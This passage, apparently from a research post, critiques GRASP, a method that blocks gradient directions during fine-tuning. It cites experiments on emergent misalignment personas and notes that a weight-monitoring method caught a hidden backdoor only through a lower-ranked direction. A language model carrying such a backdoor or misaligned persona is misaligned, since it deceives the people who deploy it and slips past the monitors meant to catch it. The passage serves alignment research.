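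GRASP takes its directions from weight updates, and Nadaf found that these directions differ from those visible in activations. A third test is therefore more relevant to GRASP. Nadaf extracted eight directions from the weight updates of models that were already misaligned and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to them, but misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. This shows that blocking weight directions associated with misalignment is not enough in general, but it doesn't refute GRASP, which extracts a separate direction for each matrix from an update on the same dataset.

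Nadaf also measured how far the first training step moves the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code moved it only about 7% further than the educational version of the same code. If the malicious persona dominated the gradient, the difference should have been much larger. But this model barely develops emergent misalignment from insecure code, so the assumption that the persona dominates the gradient might hold better in models that do.

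The single-direction assumption is doubtful for medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* kept only the largest components of a full fine-tuning update (one that changes all the weights) and found that misalignment returned gradually as more components were added. It also found, in a separate experiment, that subtracting the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, apparently because the optimiser overcompensated. GRASP uses projection rather than subtraction, so it won't necessarily have this effect.

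Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a more general reason for caution. They trained models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight update that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. Mathematical accuracy and harmfulness fell together. GRASP's directions come from a different source, but the result shows that a large component of an update can contribute to both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

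### When surprise is the wrong sign

GRASP treats a relation as spurious if it is new to the pretrained model, consistent across the examples and concentrated in one direction. An intended behaviour can have all three properties. For example, if a company fine-tunes an English-speaking model to answer every question in French, GRASP might well stop the model from learning to do so, because the choice of language is surprising to the pretrained model, shared by every example and probably simpler to represent than the content of the answers.

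*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that the top singular vectors of weight changes correspond to newly learned behaviours, including intended ones such as solving mathematics problems. Its method monitors 20 directions per matrix. In one model with a hidden backdoor, the direction that detected the trigger was the twelfth in its matrix, so a method that takes only the first would have missed it. The top direction in the political experiment might likewise represent the casual style of Reddit posts rather than their politics.

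The opposite error occurs when the pretrained model has already learned the spurious relation. If its pretraining text mostly describes nurses as women, biographies of female nurses will match what it has learned, so the gradient for gender will be small. GRASP will then probably not block gender, even though a classifier that relies on it fails on male nurses. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call such correlations natural, but a correlation that is common in pretraining data can still change in other settings.

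In effect, GRASP compares two sources of data, the pretraining text and the fine-tuning set. Unlike IRM, it has only one source that contains the task and the attribute in the form being taught. A difference between the fine-tuning set and the pretraining text may be an accident of curation or the reason for fine-tuning. With several fine-tuning sources, one could check which differences they share. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which weakens the parts of the gradient that conflict between domains. This method could separate French from a persona found in only one source, but not from a persona found in all of them.
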